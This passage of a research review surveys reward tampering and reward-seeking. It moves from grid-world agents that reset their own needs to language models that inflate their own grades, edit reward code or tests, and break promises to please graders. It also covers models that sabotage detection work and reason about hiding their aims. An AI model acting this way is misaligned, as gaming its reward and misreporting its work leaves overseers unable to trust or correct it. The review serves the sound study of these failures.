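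As they understand his alternative, a very large number of concepts would each carry some motivational weight, so if the system revised one of them, the rest would keep its behaviour roughly the same. They see something similar in people. A Christian who loses their faith may still think it worthwhile to help the poor, because helping the poor has become valuable to them in itself and they can find new reasons for it.

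A goal spread across many learned associations can survive a misunderstanding. For example, suppose 100 associations each add 0.1 to a robot's tendency to vacuum, for a total of 10. If the robot misunderstands something and five of them reverse, each now subtracts 0.1, so the total falls to 9 and the robot still vacuums. A robot with a single written goal could go completely wrong if it misunderstood that goal.

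An artificial reward poses a different threat because it can affect many associations at once. Suppose that each time the robot tapes over its sensor, learning adds 0.01 to the pull of taping in all 100 associations. Each dose of reward then adds 1 in total, so taping is ahead after eleven doses. Having many motives protects the robot well against scattered errors, but less well against a signal that adjusts all of them. It should also help before the first dose, while the associations still favour vacuuming.

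Loosemore's second, bolder argument is that an AI with a dangerous contradiction between its goal code and its understanding would detect the contradiction and modify itself to be safe. This is hard to reconcile with the results on self-modification, because a realistic agent would have a reason to make this change only if it already cared about what its designers meant.

### What a written goal costs

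The fourth premise contrasts a learned system with an agent that rejects tampering because its utility function is about the world. That agent is an ideal. In practice, explicit goals can fail if they refer to sensor readings or if the agent misjudges changes to itself. Herd and colleagues add that trying to protect a goal from reward causes another problem.

One way to prevent motivation drift is to fix the goal in code and never let predictors of success become goals themselves. The agent still goes on learning, however, which can lead to the kind of ontological crisis Yampolskiy describes. Herd and colleagues call the general problem representation drift. For example, a person might come to think of cows as pets and start protecting them. An agent built to make as many diamonds as possible could misread its goal when it learned about quarks, even though a diamond is a fairly simple arrangement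 of carbon atoms. An agent built to make people happy might behave kindly for years and then conclude that forcing heroin on them would work better.

So a written goal can be immune to reward and still have a different effect when the agent's beliefs change. Motives that spread by association seem to cope better with such changes, as in the example of the Christian, but the same spreading leaves them open to artificial rewards.

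Agents whose goals emerge from learning are also open to imitations of what they value. Herd and colleagues imagine an agent that values cute, fluffy bunnies and decides to simulate them, which is less trouble than providing for real ones. A simulation can be like the real thing in almost every respect, so an agent whose values spread to similar things will probably come to value it. They offer the popularity of video games as weak evidence that people do this. To prevent it, they say, designers would have to define the goal so carefully that no simulation could satisfy it. This is probably the best case for the emergence claim, because the agent already values the copy, without having made a mistake or had any earlier contact with an artificial reward.

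Herd and colleagues end by comparing two designs, without saying which is safer overall. A brain-like motivation system greatly reduces representation drift but risks motivation drift and both kinds of hacking. A hard-wired goal removes motivation drift and makes hacking less likely, but it risks catastrophic representation drift.

The choice is also less clear-cut than the dilemma suggests. Herd and colleagues agree that designers could make a reinforcement learner judge changes to itself by its present values, as in current-reward-function optimisation. Conversely, *Superintelligence and wireheading* warns that a utility-based agent can still wirehead if one of its parts outgrows the rest.

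Practical pressures may determine which kind of agent gets built before the theoretical questions are settled. Herd and colleagues worried that an agent with hard-wired goals might be too difficult to build to be a real option, even if it were somewhat safer. They expected machines modelled on the brain to arrive sooner. The most capable systems today are language models, not models of the brain, but their developers don't write a utility function into them either.

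## Experiments with small agents that can alter their own reward

Whether an agent tampers with its reward depends on what it manages to learn as well as on which behavior would yield the most reward. Researchers can study this by training a small reinforcement learner that has an action for altering its own reward. The most detailed study of this kind is by Metoyer, whose grid agent has "needs" and an action that resets them.

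### Metoyer's two tasks

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. An agent that finishes at step t out of a possible T receives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, which is almost 1 for a quick solution, and an agent that fails receives 0.

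The second reward, relief, is the fall in D (the sum of the three squared needs) at each step. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, and picking something up or opening a door lowers the matching need by 1. Every need also grows by a fixed amount, such as 1/160, at each step. The agent has seven actions, the last of which is the reset in the tampering runs and does nothing in the other runs.

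The agent learned using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function predicted. Each run lasted 2 million steps. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of its attempts over the last tenth of training.

### Why relief has a cap

Over an attempt of T steps, the relief rewards add up to

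(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Every term between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. D can't be negative, so the total reward can't exceed D's starting value, D₀ = 0.75. An agent that resets its needs at once has already collected this maximum. If each need then grows to 0.1, D rises to 0.03 and the agent loses 0.03 in reward. A second press only recovers that loss.

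Discounting doesn't raise the cap. The discounted total is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

and both of the subtracted parts are zero or more.

An agent that never solves the task therefore receives at most 0.75, however often it presses. Solving the task usually yields more. The median shortest solution in DoorKey takes 17 steps, and at Metoyer's discount rate of 0.99, the task reward is then worth about 0.83 at the start. Pressing once beforehand adds the 0.75.

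After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that on every layout, some path that solves the task returns more than every path that doesn't. The check replayed the shortest solution with the needs switched on. At the growth rates used in the tampering runs, the lowest return on any layout was 1.19 without any presses and 1.46 with one or two. At the fastest growth rate, 1/20, the needs climbed so quickly during the walk that the shortest path returned 0.75 or less on 35 DoorKey layouts. Dropping the key and picking it up again on the way raised the return on those layouts to at least 0.97.

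### What the agents learned

Metoyer ran DoorKey at two growth rates, with and without normalisation, a common step that rescales PPO's learning signal to a standard spread in each batch of experience.

| Task | Growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
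| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, 71 of 80 runs succeeded without the reset, and 2 of 80 succeeded with it. The nine runs that failed without the reset had learned to farm, picking up the key over and over. Farming didn't benefit the agents either, because their other two needs kept growing.

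With normalisation on, PPO trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. After the addition of needs that grow by 1/160, the agent solved it in all 20 runs when it couldn't reset those needs, but in 1 of 20 when it could.

The agents that failed still spent most of their steps on actions other than pressing the button. In DoorKey they pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps at the slower growth rate and on 27% or 19% at the faster one, while an agent choosing at random would press on about 14%. Their other choices were also close to random. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of attempts. Metoyer concludes, more cautiously, that PPO failed to learn the task and adjusted its pressing to the growth rate. This behavior is less dramatic than the solve counts suggest and quite unlike that of Olds's rats. But the reset clearly caused the failure, since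 the same learner with the same random seeds mostly succeeded without it.

### A failure of the learner

The dominance proof in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes a setting where a perfect learner would tamper at every step. In Metoyer's tasks, a perfect learner would instead press once or twice and then solve the puzzle. The DoorKey agents with the reset typically earned a discounted total of about 0.7, less than half of what was available, so they did badly even on the reward that PPO was training them to increase.

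Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses about 91 times in 640 steps, which keeps its needs low and should earn it most of the cap. The trained agents, which were nearly random, collected 93–96% of the cap. Relief also arrives every few steps, while the agent rarely reaches the goal. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset, the agent reached the goal at least once, usually early, but these chance successes rarely taught it the task.

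At the slower growth rate with normalisation on, the agent solved DoorKey in 1 of 20 runs when pressing had no penalty, 3 of 20 when each press subtracted 0.01 from its reward, and all 20 when the penalty was 0.1 or 1. With the 0.01 penalty, pressing on one step in seven reduces discounted reward by about 0.14, which leaves most of the benefit of the relief. With the 0.1 penalty, the reduction is about 1.4, more than the relief can ever be worth. These results fit Metoyer's explanation but don't prove it.

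Metoyer solved a smaller grid exactly and found that the best policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. Even without a penalty, pressing was worth only 0.012 more than never pressing. PPO lost the much larger task reward by pursuing an exploit that hardly improved the best possible score.

Metoyer recorded predictions before each later round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed:

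- At a price of 0.1, Metoyer expected the agents to go on tampering and only 3 of 20 runs to solve the task.
- At least a fifth of the runs that reached the goal and later failed were supposed to have partly learned the task first. Only 7 of 77 had, so most of these agents had no skill to lose.
- Farming was supposed to appear in KeyCorridor too, in 12 of 20 runs at the fastest growth rate. It didn't persist in any.
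- A formula for the temptation to farm implied that a discount rate of 0.95 would nearly stop it, but 7 of 10 runs still farmed.
- Metoyer thought farming took hold because agents discovered it before the goal. Starting them in the goal room early in training made no difference: 10 of 20 farmed, against 9 of 20 otherwise.

Knowing the reward formula exactly was evidently not enough to predict what PPO would do with it.

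### Snakes with a drug

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) had earlier tried to produce addiction on purpose, in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They added a "drug" to the game Snake, in which the player steers a snake around a grid, here 8 × 8, eating seeds and avoiding the walls and the snake's own body. A seed gives a reward of 20 and lengthens the snake by one square. The drug gives k times that reward but lengthens the snake by u squares, which makes the rest of the game harder. A snake counts as addicted if it takes the drug for the immediate reward at the expense of its total reward.

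They derived two conditions that together should guarantee addiction. First, k/u must be below 1, so that the drug pays less than seeds for the space it uses up. Second, the immediate gain must outweigh anything the snake could still earn, which requires

(k − 1)/γ > 64 − 4 = 60

where 64 is the number of squares and 4 is the snake's starting length.

They then trained snakes by Q-learning with γ = 0.9. The drug did nothing in one version, had k = 1.5 and u = 4 in another, and had k = 6 and u = 8 in the last. The paper presents the last version as meeting both conditions, but (6 − 1)/0.9 is only about 5.6. To reach 60, k would have to be above 55 and u higher still, so a single dose would nearly fill the board.

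Snakes whose drug was rewarding scored lower than snakes whose drug did nothing. They also ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but Behzadan and colleagues report that this difference was not significant. The lower scores aren't strong evidence of addiction either, because eating the drug, even by accident, makes the snake grow by 4 or 8 squares at a time, which makes the game harder. The experiment tests short-sightedness, since the drug's reward is an ordinary one that learning can come to predict, unlike the surge in Redish's model, and the snake never alters its reward channel.

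### A television in the maze

Some agents receive a curiosity reward, which is high when they fail to predict what they see next. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents to find a goal at the far end of a nine-room maze. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while those that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

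The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random, so an agent could surprise itself at any time. Learning slowed drastically, although Burda and colleagues note that some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) overstates this result when it describes an agent that learns to switch channels forever.

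Changing the channel is gaming rather than wireheading, since the pictures really are unpredictable and the reward measures this correctly. Like Metoyer's reset, it gives the agent reward on demand without advancing the task. But curiosity reward isn't capped the way relief is, and a random channel stays surprising no matter how often the agent switches.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) repeated the test in MiniGrid, using the same spare action that Metoyer later turned into a reset. The noisy TV greatly reduced exploration by an ordinary curious agent but hardly affected an agent whose curiosity reward discounts inherently unpredictable noise.

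Noise that an agent can't control may distract it less. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), such noise lowered the success rates of two learners by about 8% and 11%, but the tasks and learners differ too much for a close comparison.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) constructed a simple environment in which maximising any of several standard curiosity-type rewards is not the best way to gather information. Better learning would not solve this problem, because the fault lies in the reward itself.

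### When cheating pays as well as working

Other small experiments make cheating at least as rewarding as doing the task. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a robot in a 5 × 5 room with four patches of dirt. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its sensor can't distinguish between the two. Trained on the sensor's count of clean squares, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 and put no dirt in the bin.

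Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt and for failing to deliver it, and added demonstrations of actual cleaning to the training. The robot stopped using the rug and delivered two patches of dirt, but was still carrying a third when time ran out. This fix requires the designer to know about the rug in advance. Osei also trained and tested the robot on a single layout, so it may have learned little about cleaning any other room.

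Agents can also gain reward by blocking the camera in the box-pushing grid that Farquhar and colleagues used to test short-sighted training. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from their released data that ordinarily trained agents cheated in 91.5% of attempts, while short-sighted agents with perfect approval never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best resulting agent never cheated either, but after very brief training it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, so its lack of cheating is little evidence that the training is safe.

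*Motif* (2023) describes agents trained in NetHack, a dungeon game, with one reward for finding a character called the oracle, deep underground, and another based on a language model's judgement of which game events looked promising. The agents learned to tamper with their own input by waiting near the surface for a particular monster, killing it and eating its hallucinogenic corpse. If they then left another monster alone, it might appear to them as the oracle, and the program that checked for success would give the reward. Agents trained on the oracle reward alone never learned to do this, apparently because they lacked the skills to survive long enough. Slightly rewording the language model's prompt produced agents that went down and looked for the real oracle.

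### From grids to larger systems

In a small task, a researcher can add or remove a single action and compare the results from the same random seeds. Some small tasks are also simple enough to calculate what a perfect learner would do, which nobody can do for a large language model working on a real codebase. Metoyer used such a calculation to attribute the problem to PPO rather than the reward.

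The solve counts don't carry over to other systems. Metoyer made the reset always available and without penalty, and used almost the same PPO settings throughout, including the one that encourages random behaviour. With only seven actions to choose from, an agent was bound to hit the reset by accident. None of these agents had to work out that it had a reward channel, hide its tampering or defend what it had gained, so the experiments provide little evidence for or against the arguments about foresight and takeover.

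Larger models can fail for a different reason. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid tasks. In one task, the models earned reward for crossing arrows in the right direction around a track. They learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, which earned about 22, although completing laps would have earned about 50. The exploit wasn't the best policy in Metoyer's study either, but the PPO agents there had stayed close to random. These models were competent enough to collect the nearest reward, and then stopped looking for anything better.

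A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, completed laps without any training on the task. The same model also scored well in another grid, which tests whether an agent avoids a tile that may shut it down. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that the model had mistaken the tile for an item to collect.

Greater ability therefore helped in the lap task, but in NetHack it let agents use an exploit that weaker agents couldn't reach. *AI Finds A Way* argues from 26 cases that large pretrained models have not eliminated such failures and can make them worse. The cases were chosen because they were surprising, so they show what can happen but not how often.

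Metoyer speculates that a language model might behave as the grid agents did if its training combined a score it could raise for itself with a rare reward for real success, but none of the grid experiments tests this.

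## Language models that can influence their own grading

A language model that grades its own work can raise its score without improving the work. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to see whether they would learn to do this when the grade was also their reward.

### Models that set their own reward

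The models had three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Africa and Ting scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
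|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score |
| Honest | Yes | The true score |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

In both the honest and self-grade conditions, the model received the same prompts and wrote an answer followed by a grade between 0 and 1. Any difference between the conditions must therefore come from letting the grade set the reward.

When Llama set its own reward on summarisation (the self-grade condition), its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, where it couldn't set its own reward, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

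Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, it was about 0.92 in the self-grade condition, but also about 0.55 in the honest condition. Training can't easily explain the 0.55, because an answer in the honest condition earned the same reward whatever grade followed it. Africa and Ting attribute it to overconfidence the models had from the start. ROUGE may also exaggerate the gap, since it gives a low score to a good summary worded differently from the reference.

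That leaves about 0.37 as the effect of controlling the reward. If the honest condition produced summaries about as good as the control's, its average grade was about 0.75. In that case, letting the grade set the reward raised the grade by about 0.2 and lowered accuracy by about 0.15.

Grade inflation on the film reviews was only about 0.20 in the self-grade condition. Africa and Ting suggest that a model turns to the certain reward sooner when a task is ambiguous and honest work seems unlikely to score well. But the low figure may just mean that the task was easy, since a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't inflate its grades by more than 0.2, even if it gives itself full marks every time.

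Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks once it could set its own reward. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but it still got about 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that sufficiently capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up. This doesn't fit the set-up very well, because the grade was the only reward. Mistral may instead have kept a skill it already had. Once a model gives itself full marks for every answer, training no longer favours right answers over wrong ones.

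The self-grade result is wireheading in the strict sense, as the dominance proof in the same paper predicts. The grade was meant to measure the quality of the answer, and the models raised it without improving the answer. This is also about the easiest kind of wireheading to set up. The models didn't have to discover their reward channel or break into it, because writing a high number was one of their ordinary actions. They also didn't have to aim at reward, since training would make high grades more common even in a model that didn't know it was being trained.

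Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, removed the direct reward for high grades. A Qwen model with 2 billion parameters answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself or about moral dilemmas, and rated each answer from 0 to 9. The rating set the reward for writing the answer, not for giving the rating, so the model could gain only by writing answers that it would then rate highly.

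Zhong ran this 60 times with the same starting model, questions and question order, and every run ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed to have feelings, one became a Party loyalist, and one wrote hyphenated nonsense. Another declared its own draft complete and worth full marks. Zhong, who describes the work as a toy project, calls the last case reward hacking. It also resembles wireheading, but the model had no criteria for its ratings, so it is hard to say what they were meant to measure.

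### Cheating that spreads

In self-grading experiments, researchers give the model control of its reward channel. In an earlier study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether a model would interfere with that channel after learning to cheat in milder ways. They trained the model on a series of tasks that rewarded dishonesty. In the mildest, it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers then gave it a task it had never trained on, with access to a copy of the code that computed its reward.

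The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A comparison model that hadn't been trained to cheat never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Retraining the first model not to cheat on the milder tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

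This has the form of reward-function tampering, and it is closer to classic wireheading than a model giving itself a high grade. However, the final task was only a test, and the altered number was never used to train the model. The experiment therefore shows cheating spreading to a new target without any reinforcement for tampering itself. The model is also several generations old, so the rate is weak evidence about current models.

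*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, which Anthropic published in November 2025, studied cheating in more realistic training. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to make the tests report success for code that didn't work. Most people call this reward hacking, but it was also wireheading in the broad sense, because the tests supplied the reward.

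As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about concealing hostile aims in about half of its responses. When they had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. This wider misbehaviour is neither wireheading nor reward-seeking, because it brought the model no reward.

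The researchers could largely prevent the cheating from leading to other misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but its success suggests that the model had been learning something like "I am the kind of system that breaks rules", and that permission to cheat kept it from learning this. The result is troubling because a bad reward changed much more than the behaviour that earned it, and how much it changed depended on a few words of instruction.

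### Following the grader

A model that cheats on tests may have learned tricks without having any notion of a grader. We would expect this if Turner is right that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. To show that a model aims at reward, researchers have to show that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, measured reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about it. A model that gets high reward without such beliefs is not reward-seeking under this definition.

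A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make the grader reward something the developers didn't intend. They could have written the grader's preferences into the prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that.

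Instead, they fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, training manuals and transcripts of company meetings. In one set, an automatic OpenAI grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party prefers, never an AI acting on those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

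Both copies then wrote code. If the copy that associates single quotation marks with the grader uses them much more often than the other copy, the model is favoring the grader. The researchers repeated the test with two other programming style choices, neither of which has a right answer.

The experiment needed two parties with opposite preferences because of a problem in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law required a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model might follow a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. Teaching the model that users want the opposite rules out that explanation.

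To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership, then tested whether the method could tell them apart. It nearly always could, but the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers offer a plausible explanation: the original model already leaned towards the grader, and the training to please users had worked least well. Still, the failure means that the sign of a single result is less reliable than a comparison between two versions of a model.

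### How o3 changed during training

They then applied the method to four stages of one training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. These versions had been trained for capability but not safety, so none is the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies at each stage to cover every pair of parties, every style and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and EU law, so training hadn't simply made the model more responsive to anything it read in the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

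Quotation marks are harmless, so they also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then had to choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the opposite. These are the shares of trials in which each broke its promise:

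| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The odds are the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of keeping it. For the late version, they are 0.87/0.13 (about 6.7) in one case and 0.09/0.91 (about 0.1) in the other. Odds make the comparison fairer because a percentage already near 0 or 100 has little room to move. Højmark and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds in their tests of coding style for the same reason.

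The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it had seen any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour, possibly because it already assumed that finishing the task earns reward. However, it nearly stopped breaking promises after learning that the grader rewards honesty. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to regulators, and the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

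Sometimes the model wrote out its reasons. In one trial, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but then reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, and broke its promise. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript because it was striking, so the percentages are better evidence.

These behaviors are reward-seeking but not wireheading. The models did what they believed the grader rewarded, whether that meant changing their coding style or breaking a promise, but they did not tamper with the reward channel. If a grader did reward completion at any cost, it would have been working as written.

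The results for two other models link reward-seeking more closely to tampering. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks, and both had learned to alter the files that tested their code. Those tests determined the reward, so altering the files was tampering with the reward channel.

On short Python tasks, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned altering test files, so learning to tamper seems to have come with a broader tendency to please graders.

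Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence has limits. The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems, unlike the long projects where misbehaviour would matter most. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

### Signs in newer models

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from more recent models. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading. The model wrote nothing about a grader in these episodes, so someone reading only its written reasoning would miss them.

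For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also intervened on the model's internal representation of the grader. Weakening this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the representation was helping the model to earn reward. This is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than a correlation, though it again involved no tampering.

The evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code meant to reveal information about hidden tests. This is reward hacking only in the looser sense of cheating on a task, because the evaluation had no reward signal to raise. The cheating alone can't show whether the model cared about a grader or had picked up a habit in training.

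### Why training might favour reward-seeking

The o3 result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports no such effect in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks.

Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs firmly enough to affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, who had warned about the second possibility, had to revise their documents and fine-tuning many times before the method worked reliably. This makes a negative result on a new model hard to interpret, and a positive result from one training run harder to trust.

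A theory of when reward-seeking emerges would help explain such differences. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose a mathematical framework called trait selection decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They aim to test arguments that researchers have so far made mostly in words, and to find out which pressures make unwanted traits spread.

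*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model receives reward 1,000 times. If every reward comes from the same task, a habit that works only on that task can be reinforced 1,000 times. If the rewards are spread evenly over 100 tasks, a habit that works on only one of them is reinforced only about 10 times. Working out what the grader rewards can help on all 100 tasks, so it can still be reinforced 1,000 times.

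In the essay's toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. The boundary between dominating and not is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of starting probability against training variety. Each tenfold drop in starting probability thus multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

The number of training tasks may partly reconcile the o3 result with Turner's example of an AI that learns to put away trash. That AI has one task, so habits specific to trash are enough to earn all its reward. In a language model trained on thousands of different tasks, a general habit of working out what the grader will reward would increase reward much more.

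Reward-seeking also complicates training for developers, who normally add variety to stop a model from learning shortcuts. If an agent learns to run right because the coin it should collect is always on the right, they can move the coin to the left. A reward-seeker would work out that the grader now rewards going left, and collect the coin there. As long as it predicts the grader correctly, it earns as much reward as a model that does what its developers intend, so training does not favor either.

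Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training can favour a family of motives that lead to highly rewarded behaviour, and that reward-seeking is only one of them. It also argues that it is far from certain that any of these motives will arise, because techniques such as inoculation prompting can help well-intentioned motives receive nearly as much reward. Højmark and colleagues are more cautious about inoculation prompting because it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

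Models may also differ in why they seek reward. One might value the grader's approval for its own sake, while another might want approval only to keep developers from modifying it before it can pursue some other goal. The first would have a motive to seize the reward process if it could. The second would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect what it cared about, and it might never tamper with its reward channel. The experiments on o3 can't distinguish the two, because both would do what they believe the grader rewards while the grader still has power over them.
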